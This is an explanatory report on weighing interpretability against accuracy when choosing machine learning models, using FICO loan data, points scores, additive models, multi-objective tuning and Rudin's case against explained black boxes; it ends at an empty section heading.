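# Interpretability as a criterion in choosing machine learning models: fairness, explanation, safety and public acceptance alongside accuracy

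## Choosing a model by more than its error rate

A predictive model is a formula, fitted to past cases, that uses the facts of a new case to estimate its outcome. Banks use such models to assess loan applicants, doctors to assess patients' risks, and courts to assess whether a defendant is likely to be arrested again. Developers usually fit several models and choose the one that makes the fewest errors on cases not used for fitting. Many researchers want developers to consider interpretability too, which is the degree to which a person can understand how a model arrives at its predictions. They argue that understanding a model promotes fairness, safety and public acceptance and helps explain predictions to the people affected, and that the error rate measures none of these benefits.

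### Training and comparing models

Lending is a good running example because FICO, the company behind the main US consumer credit score, has released real loan records to researchers. They cover 10,459 homeowners who applied for a line of credit secured on their house. Each record has 23 inputs from credit bureau files, such as the average age of the person's accounts, and shows whether the borrower fell about 90 days behind within two years. Roughly 52% did, so these are unusually risky borrowers.

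Suppose a bank wants to predict that outcome. It first picks a form for the model, say a weighted sum of the inputs converted into a probability, which statisticians know as logistic regression. Training then means finding good weights, and for that the bank needs a predictive loss: a number that measures how far the predictions fall from the true outcomes. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, used the standard loss for yes-or-no outcomes. Write p for the predicted probability of default, and y for what happened (1 for a default, 0 for repayment):

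loss = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

For a borrower who defaulted, only the first term counts. A prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a prediction of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, so confident mistakes add a lot to the loss. A computer averages the loss over all the training cases and adjusts the weights until the average stops falling.

A low loss on the training cases is weak evidence that a model will predict new cases well, since a flexible enough model can in effect memorise the training cases. In *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*, Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020) therefore began by splitting the FICO records at random into 7,844 for training and 2,615 held out for the final comparison. Random forests, which pool the votes of many decision trees, did visibly better on the training records than on the held-out ones,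 a common sign of memorising.

Chen and colleagues split the records into ten parts and tested 29 model variants on each part after training them on the other nine. Their own design classified 73.8% of held-out borrowers correctly. On the same prepared inputs, XGBoost (a popular method that adds up many small decision trees) classified 73.2% correctly, logistic regression 73.1% and a random forest 69.7%. Accuracy varied by about two percentage points from one part to the next, so the order of the top three is unreliable.

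The usual rule is still to choose the model at the top of such a table, and there are decent reasons for it. The held-out borrowers stand in for next month's applicants, so fewer errors on them should mean fewer bad loans and fewer good customers turned away. The rule also treats every kind of model alike, and anyone with the data can check the result. Teams differ on which score to rank by. Bücker and colleagues used the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly drawn defaulter as riskier than a randomly drawn repayer, but they too computed it on held-out cases.

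### Models people can read, and models they cannot

An interpretable model is one whose workings a person can follow. The simplest kind is a points score, such as the Apgar score, which doctors have used to rate newborns since 1952. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that learns such scores from data. One score it learned from the FICO records fits in seven lines and includes an external risk estimate, a summary rating on which higher means safer.

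| Condition | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Latest credit inquiry under a month ago, or date missing | +2 |
| Date of latest credit inquiry missing | −4 |
| Card and other revolving balances at 37% of the limit or less | −2 |
| External risk estimate of 78 or less | +2 |
| External risk estimate of 70 or less | a further +2 |
| Accounts 60 months old or less on average | +2 |
| 85% of accounts or fewer free of late payment | +2 |

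A second table converts the total into a risk of default: 8% at −4 points, 26% at 0, 41% at 2, 59% at 4, and so on up to 92% at 10. Suppose an applicant has an external estimate of 74, accounts four years old on average, balances at 30% of her limit, an inquiry three months ago and no late payments. Her total is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2, which gives a risk of 41%. She could work out by hand that if her balances rose to 40% of the limit, she would lose the two-point deduction and her risk would rise to 59%.

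A short decision tree makes a prediction from the answers to a few yes-or-no questions. An invented tree for the bank might predict repayment if the external risk estimate is above 75. Otherwise, it would predict repayment if balances are under 30% of the credit limit and default if they are not. That tree has three end points, or leaves. In *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019) keep trees short by minimizing the share of training cases a tree gets wrong plus a fixed penalty for each leaf. With a penalty of 0.01, an extra leaf has to reduce the training error by about one percentage point to be worth adding.

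An additive model sums one curve per input:

log-odds of default = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₂₃(x₂₃)

The log-odds are just the probability on another scale, with zero at 50%. Because the inputs never mix, an analyst can plot each curve alone and read off its effect. In the model by Chen and colleagues the curve for the external risk estimate is a staircase: 1.80 points below 64, 1.02 from there to 71, 0.27 to 76, −0.33 to 81, and −1.09 beyond. Risk falls at every step, as a loan officer would expect, and if one step went the wrong way she could see it and object. (Their full model nests these sums. It has ten small additive models, one for each group of related inputs, and a weighted sum that combines them.)

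Much of the growth in interest in additive models is due to a modern version, the explainable boosting machine (EBM). Boosting fits many tiny trees in sequence, each one to the errors left by the earlier trees. In an EBM each tree uses a single input, so all the trees for account age, for example, add up to one curve that fits on a page. Some EBMs also include a few terms for pairs of inputs. The bank might see one of these as a coloured grid of account age against card balance, showing extra risk where young accounts have high balances.

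XGBoost also boosts small trees, but its trees mix inputs freely and cannot be reduced to curves. A person can read one tree but not the sum of several hundred. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) notes that this leaves a lender with no table of coefficients to give a regulator. XGBoost is therefore a black box, which Rudin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, define as a formula that is either too complicated for any human to understand or proprietary. The proprietary case matters in lending because even the seven-line score would be a black box to every applicant if the bank kept it secret.

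Owners of black boxes often supply a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the prediction. One common method, LIME, varies an applicant's inputs slightly, records how the black box's output changes, and fits a small linear model to those changes. This approach is attractive because it keeps the black box's accuracy, but the explanation may not match what the model did. Chen and colleagues give the example of a consumer whose credit report has one notice that her low credit usage is good and another that she has too few open accounts. She cannot tell whether to borrow more or less, because neither notice shows how the score combines the two facts.

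### What a test score leaves out

Calculating a model's test score normally requires only its predictions and the true outcomes. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton infers that people who also ask for an interpretation must want something that those data do not capture. This gap between the stated objective and what users care about is called incompleteness.

An error rate does not measure fairness because it pools all borrowers, so two models with equal error rates can make mistakes about quite different people. The bank also has a duty not to discriminate, and Molnar points out in *Importance of Interpretability*, a chapter of an online textbook, that a lending model's loss function does not include that duty. Nor does an error rate provide an explanation. It measures whether a refusal was correct, while the refused applicant wants to know the reasons, either to contest them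 or to do better next time.

Held-out cases come from the same source as the training cases, so a safety hazard absent from one is usually absent from the other. Molnar's example is a self-driving car that recognises cyclists mainly by their two wheels. It could do very well on test images and still miss a bicycle whose side bags cover the wheels. Public acceptance is how customers, staff and voters respond to a system, and held-out data does not include their response. Molnar writes that a machine that explains its predictions will find more acceptance. That is a plausible guess, but the chapter cites no experiment that tests it.

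Some models don't raise these worries. Molnar gives the example of software that reads addresses on envelopes, since long experience shows that it works and nobody needs an explanation of its output.

### Readable in what sense, and to whom

The meaning of "interpretable" is not settled, although this report has so far treated it as if it were. Lipton found that researchers used the word for several properties, often without defining it. He distinguished three of them.

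In the strictest sense, a model is interpretable if a person can take in the whole model at once and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. Lipton calls this simulatability. The seven-line score meets this standard, but a tree with thousands of leaves or a linear model with thousands of weights does not. For this reason, Lipton does not call any family of models inherently interpretable.

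Decomposability is a weaker requirement that each input, weight and calculation have a plain meaning. An additive model with 23 curves does well by this standard, even though nobody could run it in their head. But the apparent meaning of a weight can be misleading. In Lipton's example, the weight on flu vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. An analyst who reads this weight as the effect of the vaccine could get the direction wrong.

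Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges on a unique solution, but Lipton saw no such guarantee for deep neural networks. A bank's logistic regression fitted to 5,000 obscure inputs has this kind of transparency but neither of the other two kinds.

Interpretability is hard to measure. Billa et al. (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, count the non-zero coefficients of a linear model or the nodes of a tree. They compare only models of the same family because they see no way to compare ten coefficients with ten nodes. FICO tested explanations on people instead, in a contest on the loan records. According to *AI Explainability 360* (2021), the judges gave data scientists the explanations without the predictions and asked them to predict the model's output. Accuracy made up 70% of the score and speed 30%. This test seems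 closer to what a bank would want to know, but it measures comprehension among data scientists who already knew lending.

Papers disagree on whether the definition of interpretability should depend on the reader. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) describes training as minimising error subject to the model being interpretable to a particular reader, but acknowledges that the formal conditions for this remain open. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) defines interpretability mainly by the model's form, regardless of what anyone knows about the subject. The first approach looks more useful for lending, because a credit officer understands the term "revolving balances" but an applicant may not, and a definition based on form alone would treat the model as equally interpretable to both.

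Writing for a less expert reader can also change the model. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) starts from a loan-default formula in which seven quantities carry fractional powers, and reduces it to a scorecard that flags a loan at 11 points out of 17. A further reduction leaves a tally that flags a loan when six of seven conditions hold. Anyone can use the tally, but it gives every condition the same weight, which the formula does not, so the two can disagree about a borrower. (Several of the inputs, such as interest received, exist only once the loan is running, so none of the versions could screen applicants.)

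People who accept all this still disagree about how much interpretability should count. Some treat it as one objective to weigh against accuracy and others along the Pareto front, the set of models for which no alternative is better on one criterion without being worse on another. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for interpretable models instead of explained black boxes wherever a decision can do serious harm. She also co-authored the papers by Chen, Liu and Hu. Others would let tested performance decide, and still others hold that institutions owe reasons to the people they judge, however well the model performs. Much of the disagreement is over factual questions: how much accuracy an interpretable model gives up, if any, whether it is safer and fairer in use, and whether people accept it more readily.

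## The view that interpretability is one objective among several

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, made an influential argument that models should be judged on more than accuracy. They value interpretability mainly because a person who understands a model can check it for faults that its developers had no way to measure. Other researchers treat the choice of model as an optimisation problem. They score each candidate on its errors, complexity and sometimes unfairness, then look for a good compromise.

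### The argument from incompleteness

Molnar's *Importance of Interpretability* credits Doshi-Velez and Kim with the premise that a single metric, such as accuracy, describes most real tasks incompletely. In one of their examples, a clinic's model is optimized for cholesterol control without accounting for whether patients will stick to the treatment. In another, a car engineer has data on engine failures but wants to learn how to build a better car.

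Developers can sometimes write a missing goal into the loss function, as Doshi-Velez and Kim accept. Researchers have formal definitions of privacy and of some kinds of fairness, and they have made progress on both without having to interpret a model. Many other goals are hard to specify this way. Nobody can list every test that a semi-autonomous car should pass, or every hidden factor that might make a credit score discriminatory. Developers also cannot penalise a fault they have not thought of. The paper's example is gender bias in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. Nobody put the bias there on purpose, and people noticed it only afterwards.

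In such cases, Doshi-Velez and Kim argue, people can fall back on interpretability. A lender who can see how a model reaches its predictions can judge its reasoning by criteria that the loss function left out. If a model assigns higher risk to applicants from certain postcodes, for example, a loan officer who sees this can ask whether postcode is standing in for race, even though nothing in the training procedure guarded against that. This works only if the officer notices the problem, and Doshi-Velez and Kim report no experiment on how often people do. They claim only that explanations are one way to make such gaps visible, which leaves room for others, such as audits and targeted tests.

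Incompleteness in a model's objective is different from uncertainty in its estimates. A bank with only 500 loan records can calculate a margin of error for its estimates, plan around it, and shrink it by collecting more records. But if the bank's loss function omits the duty not to discriminate, more records will not fix the omission, and no margin of error will reveal it. Interpretability is therefore not a general remedy for doubts about a model, and a team whose only problem is a small sample would do better to gather more data.

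A team may also know exactly what it wants but be unable to decide because its goals conflict. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention privacy and prediction quality. Both can be defined precisely, but nobody may know how much of one they would lose by improving the other, so people may have to decide case by case.

### When nobody needs to understand the model

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that systems do not need to be interpretable if their mistakes have no significant consequences, or if people have studied and used them for long enough to trust them. Their examples are ad servers, postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. Collision avoidance is a surprising choice, since a failure could kill hundreds of people. On their account, even a high-stakes system does not need to be interpretable if the problem is well understood and the system has a long record in use.

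Molnar accepts both exemptions. His example of a model with little impact is one that a man called Mike builds for fun to predict his friends' next holiday destinations from Facebook data. A wrong prediction would only embarrass Mike a little. If he builds a business on the predictions, errors will cost money and the model may work worse for some people because of racial bias, so the exemption no longer applies. The exemption is also narrower than it looks, because developers of harmless models still want to know why those models fail. Molnar describes an image classifier that mistakes some huskies for wolves because it has learned to treat snow as a sign of a wolf, and a developer who could see this would know what to fix.

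Molnar also thinks interpretability can do harm when people exploit it. Suppose applicants learn that holding more than two credit cards lowers their score. Someone with three can cancel one, get the loan and then order a new card, without becoming more likely to repay. This works only because the number of cards is a proxy: it correlates with repayment but does not cause it. An applicant who improves an input that does cause repayment has become a better risk, so Molnar recommends avoiding proxies where possible. Proxies can also fail when nobody is exploiting them. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu outbreaks from web searches, missed many outbreaks after people's searches changed.

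The risk of gaming seems a weaker reason than the other two for not using an interpretable model. A bank that fears gaming has reason to hide the model from applicants, but its own analysts could still read it.

### Scoring models on several criteria

A team that wants several things at once can write each of them as a function of the model. Karl, Pielok and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, set the problem up this way. Each criterion turns a candidate into a number, and lower numbers are better. For a model f that predicts loan defaults, the bank might use these three:

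L(f) = share of held-out borrowers that f classifies wrongly

C(f) = number of terms in f

U(f) = | FPR₁(f) − FPR₂(f) |

L is a simple predictive loss, the share of borrowers the model classifies wrongly. A term is one weight, condition or curve. FPR₁ is the false-positive rate in one group, say women. Among women who repaid, it is the share the model wrongly flagged as likely defaulters. FPR₂ is the same rate for men. U is therefore zero when women and men who repay are equally likely to be wrongly flagged.

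Suppose the bank has four candidates. (The figures are invented.)

| Model | Error | Terms | False-positive gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 12.0% | 400 | 6 points |
| B | 12.6% | 15 | 5 points |
| C | 14.0% | 6 | 3 points |
| D | 14.5% | 20 | 5 points |

Model f dominates model g if it is at least as good on every criterion, so that L(f) ≤ L(g), C(f) ≤ C(g) and U(f) ≤ U(g), and strictly better on at least one. B dominates D because it has fewer errors, fewer terms and the same gap, so a bank that cares only about these three numbers has no reason to choose D. The remaining models form the Pareto front. A has the lowest error, C has the fewest terms and the smallest gap, and B lies between them on all three criteria, so the bank needs another rule to choose among them.

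The simplest rule is a weighted sum. Leave the gap aside for now and minimise

L(f) + λ C(f)

with the error in percentage points. The weight λ is the price of a term. At λ = 0.01, the bank would accept one more percentage point of error to be rid of 100 terms. A then scores 12.0 + 4.0 = 16.0, B scores 12.6 + 0.15 = 12.75 and C scores 14.0 + 0.06 = 14.06, so B wins.

The choice changes where two models' scores are equal. A and B tie when 12.0 + 400λ = 12.6 + 15λ, which gives λ = 0.6/385, or about 0.0016. B and C tie when 12.6 + 15λ = 14.0 + 6λ, which gives λ = 1.4/9, or about 0.16. The bank should choose A below the lower value, C above the higher one, and B in between. The higher value is about a hundred times the lower, so managers who disagree considerably about how much weight to give complexity could still agree on B. Fairness can be added to the score in the same way, as a term μ U(f).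 With λ at 0.01, C overtakes B once μ exceeds about 0.66, meaning the bank would accept 0.66 points of extra error to narrow the gap by one point.

Karl and colleagues point out that many ordinary training methods already minimise a weighted sum, because they add a penalty for complexity to the loss, as Hu, Rudin and Seltzer do with their penalty per leaf. Developers usually set the weight to whatever value gives the fewest errors on held-out data, so simplicity is only a means to accuracy. Here the bank wants simplicity for another reason and has to decide how much accuracy to give up for it. Karl and colleagues doubt that people can specify this before they have seen the alternatives, so they prefer to compute the Pareto front first and let experts choose from it.

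A weighted sum can also miss good compromises, such as a model E with 13.5% error, 12 terms and a gap of 5 points. Nothing dominates E, since B has more terms and C makes more errors. On error plus weighted terms, E beats B only if λ is above 0.9/3 = 0.3, and beats C only if λ is below 0.5/6, or about 0.083. No weight satisfies both conditions, so E never wins. On a plot with terms along the bottom and error up the side, E lies above the straight line from B to C. Minimising a weighted sum amounts to sliding a straight line out from the bottom-left corner until it touches a model, and the line always reaches B or C before E. The method therefore finds only models where the front bulges towards that corner.

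The constraint method, which caps some criteria and minimises another, can find E. With a cap of 12 terms, E has the fewest errors. With a cap of 13% on error, B has the fewest terms. With a cap of 4 points on the gap, only C qualifies. Caps suit requirements that have a natural threshold, such as Karl and colleagues' example of a fairness target beyond which further improvement is unnecessary. A small change in a cap can change the result substantially. If the bank lowers its cap on error from 13% to 12.5%, its choice moves from a model with 15 terms to one with 400. If it caps the gap at 2 points, no candidate qualifies, which is useful to know before launch.

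Teams can combine a weighted average with a minimum performance requirement. Kia and Passerini (2016), in *Interpretability in Linear Brain Decoding*, worked on models that predict a person's mental state from brain recordings. They scored each model by a weighted average of interpretability and performance, but gave a score of zero to any model whose performance fell below a threshold.

A popular rule of thumb is to take the simplest model within a margin of the best. This is the constraint method with the cap on error set relative to the lowest error found. The lowest error here is 12.0%, so A and B fall within a margin of one point, and B is the simpler. A margin of two points also includes C and E, and C is the simplest of the four. Researchers usually use the term "Rashomon set" for all the models in a class that fall within such a margin, not just the few a team has trained. A sensible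 margin would account for noise in the test scores. Given the two-point swings in accuracy that Chen and colleagues saw on the FICO records, a bank might struggle to show that a lead of 0.6 points was real.

Dominance rules out fewer models as a team adds criteria, because a model can remain undominated by doing well on just one of them. In *A data-science pipeline to enable the Interpretability of Many-Objective Feature Selection*, Njoku, Abelló and colleagues (2023) chose inputs for a model that predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital. They used six criteria: the number of inputs, the redundancy among them, two measures of predictive performance and two of fairness between genders. The search returned 52 sets of inputs, none of which dominated another. Balanced accuracy ranged only from 50.5% to 54.2%, and guessing would give 50%, so a model can be undominated without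 being good enough to use.

Njoku and colleagues then ranked the 52 sets, weighting each criterion by the range of its values divided by their standard deviation. This gave the most weight to the number of inputs and the least to equality of error rates between genders. They suggest this calculation for when no expert can rank the criteria. Even then it seems a poor substitute for expert judgment, since the spread of a score across candidate models has little to do with how much unequal errors matter to patients.

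### Measuring complexity

Researchers often measure complexity by counting rules, tree levels or non-zero coefficients, according to *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2019), but these counts can only be used to compare models of the same kind. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, proposed measures that apply to any model, because they depend only on how a model's predictions change with its inputs.

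The idea is that any prediction function splits into a sum of parts, as another chapter of Molnar's textbook, *Functional Decomposition*, explains. With three inputs, the sum is

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + f₁₃(x₁, x₃) + f₂₃(x₂, x₃) + f₁₂₃(x₁, x₂, x₃)

Here f₀ is a baseline, the parts with one input are main effects, and the rest are interactions. The number of possible parts doubles with each added input. The FICO records have 23 inputs, which gives 2²³, or about 8.4 million, possible parts, including 23 main effects and 253 interactions between two inputs. An additive model has only the baseline and the main effects.

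Molnar and colleagues measure the number of inputs that a model uses, the strength of its interactions and the complexity of its main effects. According to *Feature Interactions*, a documentation page for scikit-explain, which computes these measures, an interaction strength near 0 means that the model is almost purely additive. A main effect complexity of 1 means that the effects are straight lines, and higher values mean more complicated curves. Molnar and colleagues search for models that keep all three measures and the loss low. They report that post-hoc explanations of such models are more compact and more reliable. This makes sense because a plot of one input's average effect can mislead when the effect depends heavily on other inputs.

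Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, use simple proportions instead. For a dataset with p inputs, they define

NF = inputs used / p

NI = interacting pairs / (p(p − 1)/2)

NNM = non-monotone inputs / p

A model uses an input if changing that input can change the prediction. Two inputs interact if the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. Increasing a non-monotone input raises the prediction over part of the input's range and lowers it over another part. Lenders often insist on monotone effects.

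Suppose a model uses 10 of the 23 FICO inputs, so NF is 0.43. If account age interacts with card balances, and card balances interact with recent inquiries, Schneider and colleagues also count account age and recent inquiries as an interacting pair, to penalise interactions among three or more inputs. The model then has 3 interacting pairs out of a possible 253, so NI is 0.012. If two of its inputs have non-monotone effects, NNM is 0.087.

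Schneider and colleagues search for good compromises by starting with 100 candidate configurations of XGBoost. Each configuration specifies which inputs to leave out, how to group the rest so that only inputs in the same group may interact, and whether the effects in each group must be monotone. In every round, the algorithm combines and randomly alters existing configurations to make ten new ones. It then keeps the configurations that lie closest to the front and are well spread along it.

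They tested their search on 20 classification tasks, with ten runs each, against an EBM, a sparse linear model, a random forest and ordinary XGBoost. On average, the search found a model that dominated the random forest in 81% of runs, the EBM in 46%, ordinary XGBoost in 40% and the linear model in 30%. The most accurate models it found performed about as well as XGBoost tuned for accuracy alone, and they used fewer inputs, interactions and non-monotone effects.

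The comparison with the EBM depends partly on the scoring. An EBM gives every input some effect, so Schneider and colleagues scored it as using all of them. They also counted all of its inputs as non-monotone, because the EBM software could not guarantee monotone curves. Even if every curve were monotone, the EBM would still get the worst possible score on shape. They scored ordinary XGBoost by the same rule. In some runs the EBM also trained so slowly that they had to use its default settings. The EBM may therefore have lost for reasons that would not matter to an analyst, who can read the model curve by curve.

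### Do the counts measure understanding?

These measures are in some tension with the argument from incompleteness. Doshi-Velez and Kim want people to understand models because some goals cannot be reduced to numbers, but multi-objective tuning reduces understanding itself to a number. The procedure can still work if a lower count makes it easier for people to spot problems. But the count is only a proxy for that ability, and an optimiser will lower the count even in ways that do not help anyone.

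Schneider and colleagues concede part of this. They write that a model with low values on all three of their measures can still be complex, though they believe it will be much easier to interpret than one with high values. Lipton is more critical of this sort of precision. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, he complains that conference papers use the word "interpretability" in a quasi-mathematical way even though its meaning is unsettled.

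A toy problem in Kia and Passerini's paper shows how measuring interpretability by a count can fail. They generated data in which only the first of two inputs affects the outcome, then added correlated noise. The most accurate linear model scored 0.988 on prediction but gave the irrelevant second input nearly twice the weight of the first. Another model scored 0.931 and had nearly correct weights of 0.99 and 0.02. Both models use two inputs, with no interactions and only straight-line effects, so they score the same on Schneider and colleagues' measures. Yet a scientist who interpreted the more accurate model would draw the wrong conclusion about the brain. Kia and Passerini instead measure interpretability as the similarity between the learned weights and the true ones. On this measure, the more accurate model scores 0.45 and the other 0.997. But calculating it requires the true weights,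 which researchers rarely know outside a simulation.

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues replaced counting with a measure from theoretical computer science, the amount of computation needed to answer questions about a prediction. One such question is how little an applicant's record would have to change to reverse a refusal. Under standard assumptions, they proved that linear models and trees are strictly more interpretable than neural networks in this sense. Whether linear models or trees were more interpretable depended on the question. These results match common opinion, which gives the definition some support. But the definition measures difficulty for computers, which can quickly answer questions about a tree with thousands of leaves, too many for any person to follow.

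These measures also treat all inputs as equally easy to understand. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) asked people how well they understood each input in two datasets, one on customers who leave a phone company and one on medical measurements used to predict whether someone smokes. After the researchers removed hasty and incomplete responses, 54 people remained, which gave about 13 or 14 ratings per input. For each dataset, the researchers took the ten inputs that best predicted the outcome and kept the five that people understood best. They compared models that used these five inputs with models that used the five best predictors. This resembles the rule of taking the simplest model within a margin, except that the criterion is familiarity instead of size.

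Using the more familiar inputs lowered balanced accuracy by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points in three of four comparisons and raised it by 0.2 in the fourth. In one smoking model, waist size, blood sugar and LDL cholesterol replaced triglycerides and two liver enzymes. The ratings were noisy, and some were odd. People rated "hearing (left)" as the hardest medical input, probably because they did not know the scale doctors use to record it. The respondents were a convenience sample and not the people who would use such models. Rossberg and colleagues have not yet tested whether anyone understands the new explanations better, so the study mainly demonstrates a method.

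Doshi-Velez and Kim anticipated the problem with stand-ins and proposed testing with people first. The best evidence comes from experts doing their real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with a model's help. Cheaper experiments give ordinary people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from an input and an explanation, or saying what would have to change to alter that output. Counts that need no human subjects, such as the number of terms in a model, are most appropriate once such experiments have shown that they track something useful. Whether they do may depend on the reader. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect that some experts will prefer a larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller and more opaque one, so a rule that always rewards fewer terms would favor the wrong model for them.

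The bank could follow this advice with modest effort. Counts are good enough to discard D and reduce a long list of candidates to a few. The bank could then show models B and C to its credit officers and ask them to predict each model's output for a set of applicants, and to find a fault planted in each model. If the officers did as well with 15 terms as with 6, the nine extra terms would be harmless, and the only remaining reason to accept C's higher error would be its smaller false-positive gap.

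## The view that high-stakes decisions need interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, often trains models by minimising a loss plus a penalty for complexity, as the multi-objective researchers do. But when a decision can do serious harm, she does not accept a black box as a candidate on the Pareto front, even if it comes with an explanation.

*Interpretable Machine Learning*, the survey she wrote with five colleagues, exempts from her rule low-stakes uses such as advertising, and tasks where a person can check and correct the output, such as outlining the chambers of the heart on a scan. It does not exempt self-driving cars, even very reliable ones, because after a crash nobody could say why the vision system failed. Here she disagrees with Doshi-Velez and Kim, who would exempt even aircraft collision avoidance because of its long record in use.

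### Why an explained black box is not enough

Rudin's central argument is about faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation agrees with what the model computes. She treats a post-hoc explanation as a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. If it matched the black box in every case, the developer could discard the black box and use the explanation instead. So if the black box is still needed, the explanation must be wrong in some cases.

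Suppose an explanation model agrees with a bank's black box on 90% of applicants. Rudin argues that a tenth of the explanations are then wrong, and an applicant cannot tell whether hers is one of them. The bank could catch these cases by comparing the two models' outputs, but it would have more trouble catching an explanation that matches the black box's output and gives the wrong reason for it.

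Rudin thinks this happened with COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model that imitates COMPAS can use race even if COMPAS does not. She prefers to call such imitations "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

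The argument is sound for explanations that try to reproduce a whole model, but it does not cover every explanation. A bank can rerun its black box with $1,000 less debt and truthfully tell an applicant that she would then have qualified. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, including Rudin, accept in *Position*, a July 2026 conference paper, that such a counterfactual explanation can be perfectly faithful and still be useless, for example if it tells people to change their age. Rudin similarly objects that the bank does not know which changes would be easier for the applicant. She might qualify by cutting her debt by $5,000 and raising her savings by half, or by finding a job that pays $500 more a week.

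An explanation can also be accurate but too incomplete to be useful. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected a network's output. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a dog has almost the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". *Interpretable Machine Learning* compares this to an estate agent who attributes a house's price to its roof and backyard without explaining how they affect it. A better agent would show what similar houses sold for.

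Explanations also make faults harder to find, because the developer has two models to check. If a loan officer sees an odd reason for a refusal, either the black box or the explanation could be wrong.

Rudin also worries about typing errors, which have affected COMPAS scores and sometimes bail decisions. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If each input has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, a form with 130 inputs has about a 73% chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of containing at least one error, compared with about 5% for a form with five inputs. This is a good argument for models with few inputs, but less clearly one for interpretable models. Rudin believes that COMPAS would count as interpretable if its owner published the formula, but publishing it would not reduce the number of inputs.

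Rudin's last argument is that people who know the field can correct a model they can read. COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to factor that in themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know this. She also describes predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, using records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained more by interpreting its results, finding errors in the data and reprocessing it. This is one participant's account of one project, and no other team tried the same task with black boxes.

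In another of Rudin's examples, researchers found that a neural network for reading chest X-rays was using the word "portable" on the images, which indicated the type of machine, not the state of the patient's lungs. Rudin writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have exposed the problem. If so, the example partly supports the other side, because it shows that post-hoc explanations can find serious faults, although a developer still cannot assume they will find all of them.

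### Which premises are matters of fact

The claim that a simpler imitation must differ from its original somewhere is a matter of logic. Most of the other premises are empirical, and researchers could measure how often post-hoc explanations give wrong reasons for individual decisions, how often clerks mistype inputs, and how often experts find faults in a readable model that they would otherwise miss.

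The argument depends most on the premise that an equally accurate interpretable model usually exists. Rudin expects one for most tabular data with meaningful features, because many different models often fit such data about equally well (a large Rashomon set), and some are likely to be interpretable. Where none exists, how much accuracy to give up for interpretability is a value judgment that measurement cannot settle.

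*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) disputes this premise for the data it studied. It builds a new predictor from a black box's explanations and tests how well it predicts the true outcomes. The black box had an AUC of 0.917, an additive model had 0.900, and a predictor built from SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the inputs, had 0.895. The paper concludes that a developer can keep the black box's extra accuracy and still learn nearly as much from the explanations as from the additive model.

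That is fair evidence that the explanations capture the main patterns in the data. But Rudin's complaint is about individual decisions, and an average over many cases does not show how many people were given the wrong reason. A bank also has to decide whether an extra 0.017 of AUC is worth that uncertainty, when the additive model would show exactly how each score was calculated.

### Two proposals for regulators

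European data protection law gives people some right to an explanation of automated decisions, but Rudin finds it unclear whether the explanation has to be accurate, complete or faithful. She therefore suggests two rules that apply to the model itself.

The first proposal would forbid deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Developers would have to work out with experts in the field what counts as interpretable, search seriously for such a model, and compare it with the black box on the same held-out cases. Rudin would put the burden on the seller, and she suggests treating the sale of an unnecessary black box as a form of false advertising.

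A developer cannot prove that no interpretable model exists, so a regulator would have to say how thorough a search is enough. The regulator would also have to say how close two models must be to count as equal. In the invented loan example, the bank may use model A if "equal" means no worse at all, but must use model B if it means within one percentage point and the regulator considers 15 terms readable.

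Rudin's second, less strict proposal would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The seller of A might train a short decision tree, a points score and an additive model, then publish B's 12.6% beside A's 12.0%. Buyers could then decide whether the difference justified the opacity.

This rule would be easier to follow, but the seller gains if the interpretable models do badly. Rudin complains that machine learning researchers tune rival methods carelessly to make their own look better. She expects the risk of public criticism to keep sellers honest, but critics would need the data to show that a better interpretable model was possible. The rule would therefore probably work best if an independent body ran the comparison.

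### The cost of building readable models

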